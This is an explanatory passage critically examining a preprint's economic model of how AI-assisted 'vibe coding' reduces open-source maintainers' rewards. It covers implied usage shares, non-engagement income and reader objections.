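In every row, a 70 percent fall in reward is far more than new projects can survive, and the number of shared packages falls by 70 percent. This prediction follows almost directly from the assumed equation. Whether users also lose depends on $\theta$, which nobody has measured well. If $\theta$ is as low as 1.5, the productivity gain roughly makes up for the smaller choice of packages. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it is essential for future empirical work.

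### Falling traffic when use is growing

Someone might try to estimate $v$ for a single package from its traffic and number of users. Suppose 100 people used a calendar package and all of them visited its documentation. Later, 200 people use it, but traffic is down 40 percent. If each direct user still visits as often as before, 60 people are visiting. Traffic per user is then 0.3 of its former level, so $v$ is 0.7.

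The answer depends heavily on how much use has grown:

| Use compared with before | Traffic compared with before | Traffic per user | Implied $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 times | 60% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 times | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 times | 60% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The same 40 percent fall in traffic is compatible with a vibe-coding share of anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Download counts can't show which share is right for a real package, since machines can install it many times for one user. The calculation also attributes the whole fall in traffic to AI. If ten of the missing visitors had switched to a competing calendar and other users had replaced them, the estimate would wrongly count those ten in the vibe-coding share.

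The maintainer also has 60 visitors in every row, whatever the traffic per user. If her income depends on visits, she has lost 40 percent of it, even when the implied $v$ is 0.7 or 0.9. The model leaves out this difference because it fixes the total number of users. When $v$ reaches 0.7 in the model, 70 of every 100 direct users have left and no newcomers have arrived.

In reality, AI also brings in people who would not otherwise have used the package. Daniotti and his co-authors found that developers using AI at the average US rate tried about 2.7 percent more new combinations of packages. New users who never visit the documentation raise $v$ without making the maintainer worse off. A high vibe-coding share therefore implies more harm in the model than it would for a package whose use is growing quickly, unless competing packages are also drawing away its direct users.

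### Open source that does not depend on engagement

Readers of the preprint objected that few projects depend on income from their documentation, and pointed out that much open source earns nothing. One Slashdot reader, writing in Firefox on a Linux computer, noted that practically none of that software depended on the kind of income the paper describes.

The preprint's extension of the model allows for other income:

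$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = 1-(1-\alpha)\rho v$$

$\alpha$ (alpha) is the share of reward that does not depend on how people use the package. For the rest, $\rho$ (rho) measures how much less an AI user brings in than a direct user. An AI user brings in as much as a direct user when $\rho = 0$ and nothing when $\rho = 1$. The main result assumes $\alpha = 0$ and $\rho = 1$.

For a project that gets half its reward from salaries and grants, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the loss at 70 percent vibe coding is 35 percent instead of 70. To keep the loss down to the 11 percent that new projects can survive, a project whose AI users bring in nothing would need to get 84 percent of its reward from salaries and grants. A project without that income would need each AI user to bring in at least 84 percent as much as a direct user.

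Some projects surely meet that threshold. Svelte's creator draws a salary from Vercel, and Linux has corporate contributors. Nobody knows what $\alpha$ is for open source as a whole. Koren and colleagues cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of the open-source services market in 2022. That figure is a share of customers' spending on services, and it doesn't show how much of that money reaches package maintainers.

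In reply to the objection that most maintainers earn nothing, the authors ask readers to interpret monetization broadly, to include being discovered by other developers and getting job offers. PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* quotes Koren making a similar point to The Register. He said he did not expect large projects to disappear overnight and thought good ones could still thrive. He was more worried about new projects that have not yet found an audience, and about maintainers of marginally successful ones who might lose motivation.

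This reply makes the theory relevant to far more people, but it weakens the assumption that AI users are worth nothing. If employers still value high download counts, which agents' installations raise, then $\rho$ is below 1. It seems unlikely to fall to 0.16, the level needed to protect a project with no other income, but the loss would be smaller than 70 percent.

The theory also leaves out people who publish code they wrote for themselves and do not mind whether anyone notices, which is how another Slashdot reader described open source. In the model, nobody shares a package unless the reward from its users covers the cost of packaging and maintaining it, so these people would never have published anything. In reality they have, and a fall in contact gives them no obvious reason to stop.

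The authors concede that packages also differ in visibility. Some are infrastructure that much other software depends on but few people see, while others are highly visible and have few dependents. The most visible packages have the most developer contact to lose.

That complicates one of Koren's examples. He told The Register that "the proverbial 'random person in Nebraska' may give up", referring to a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure depends on a small project that one person in Nebraska has maintained for years without thanks. The maintainer in the cartoon already gets no attention, so a flood of AI-generated reports seems more likely to make him give up than a loss of readers.
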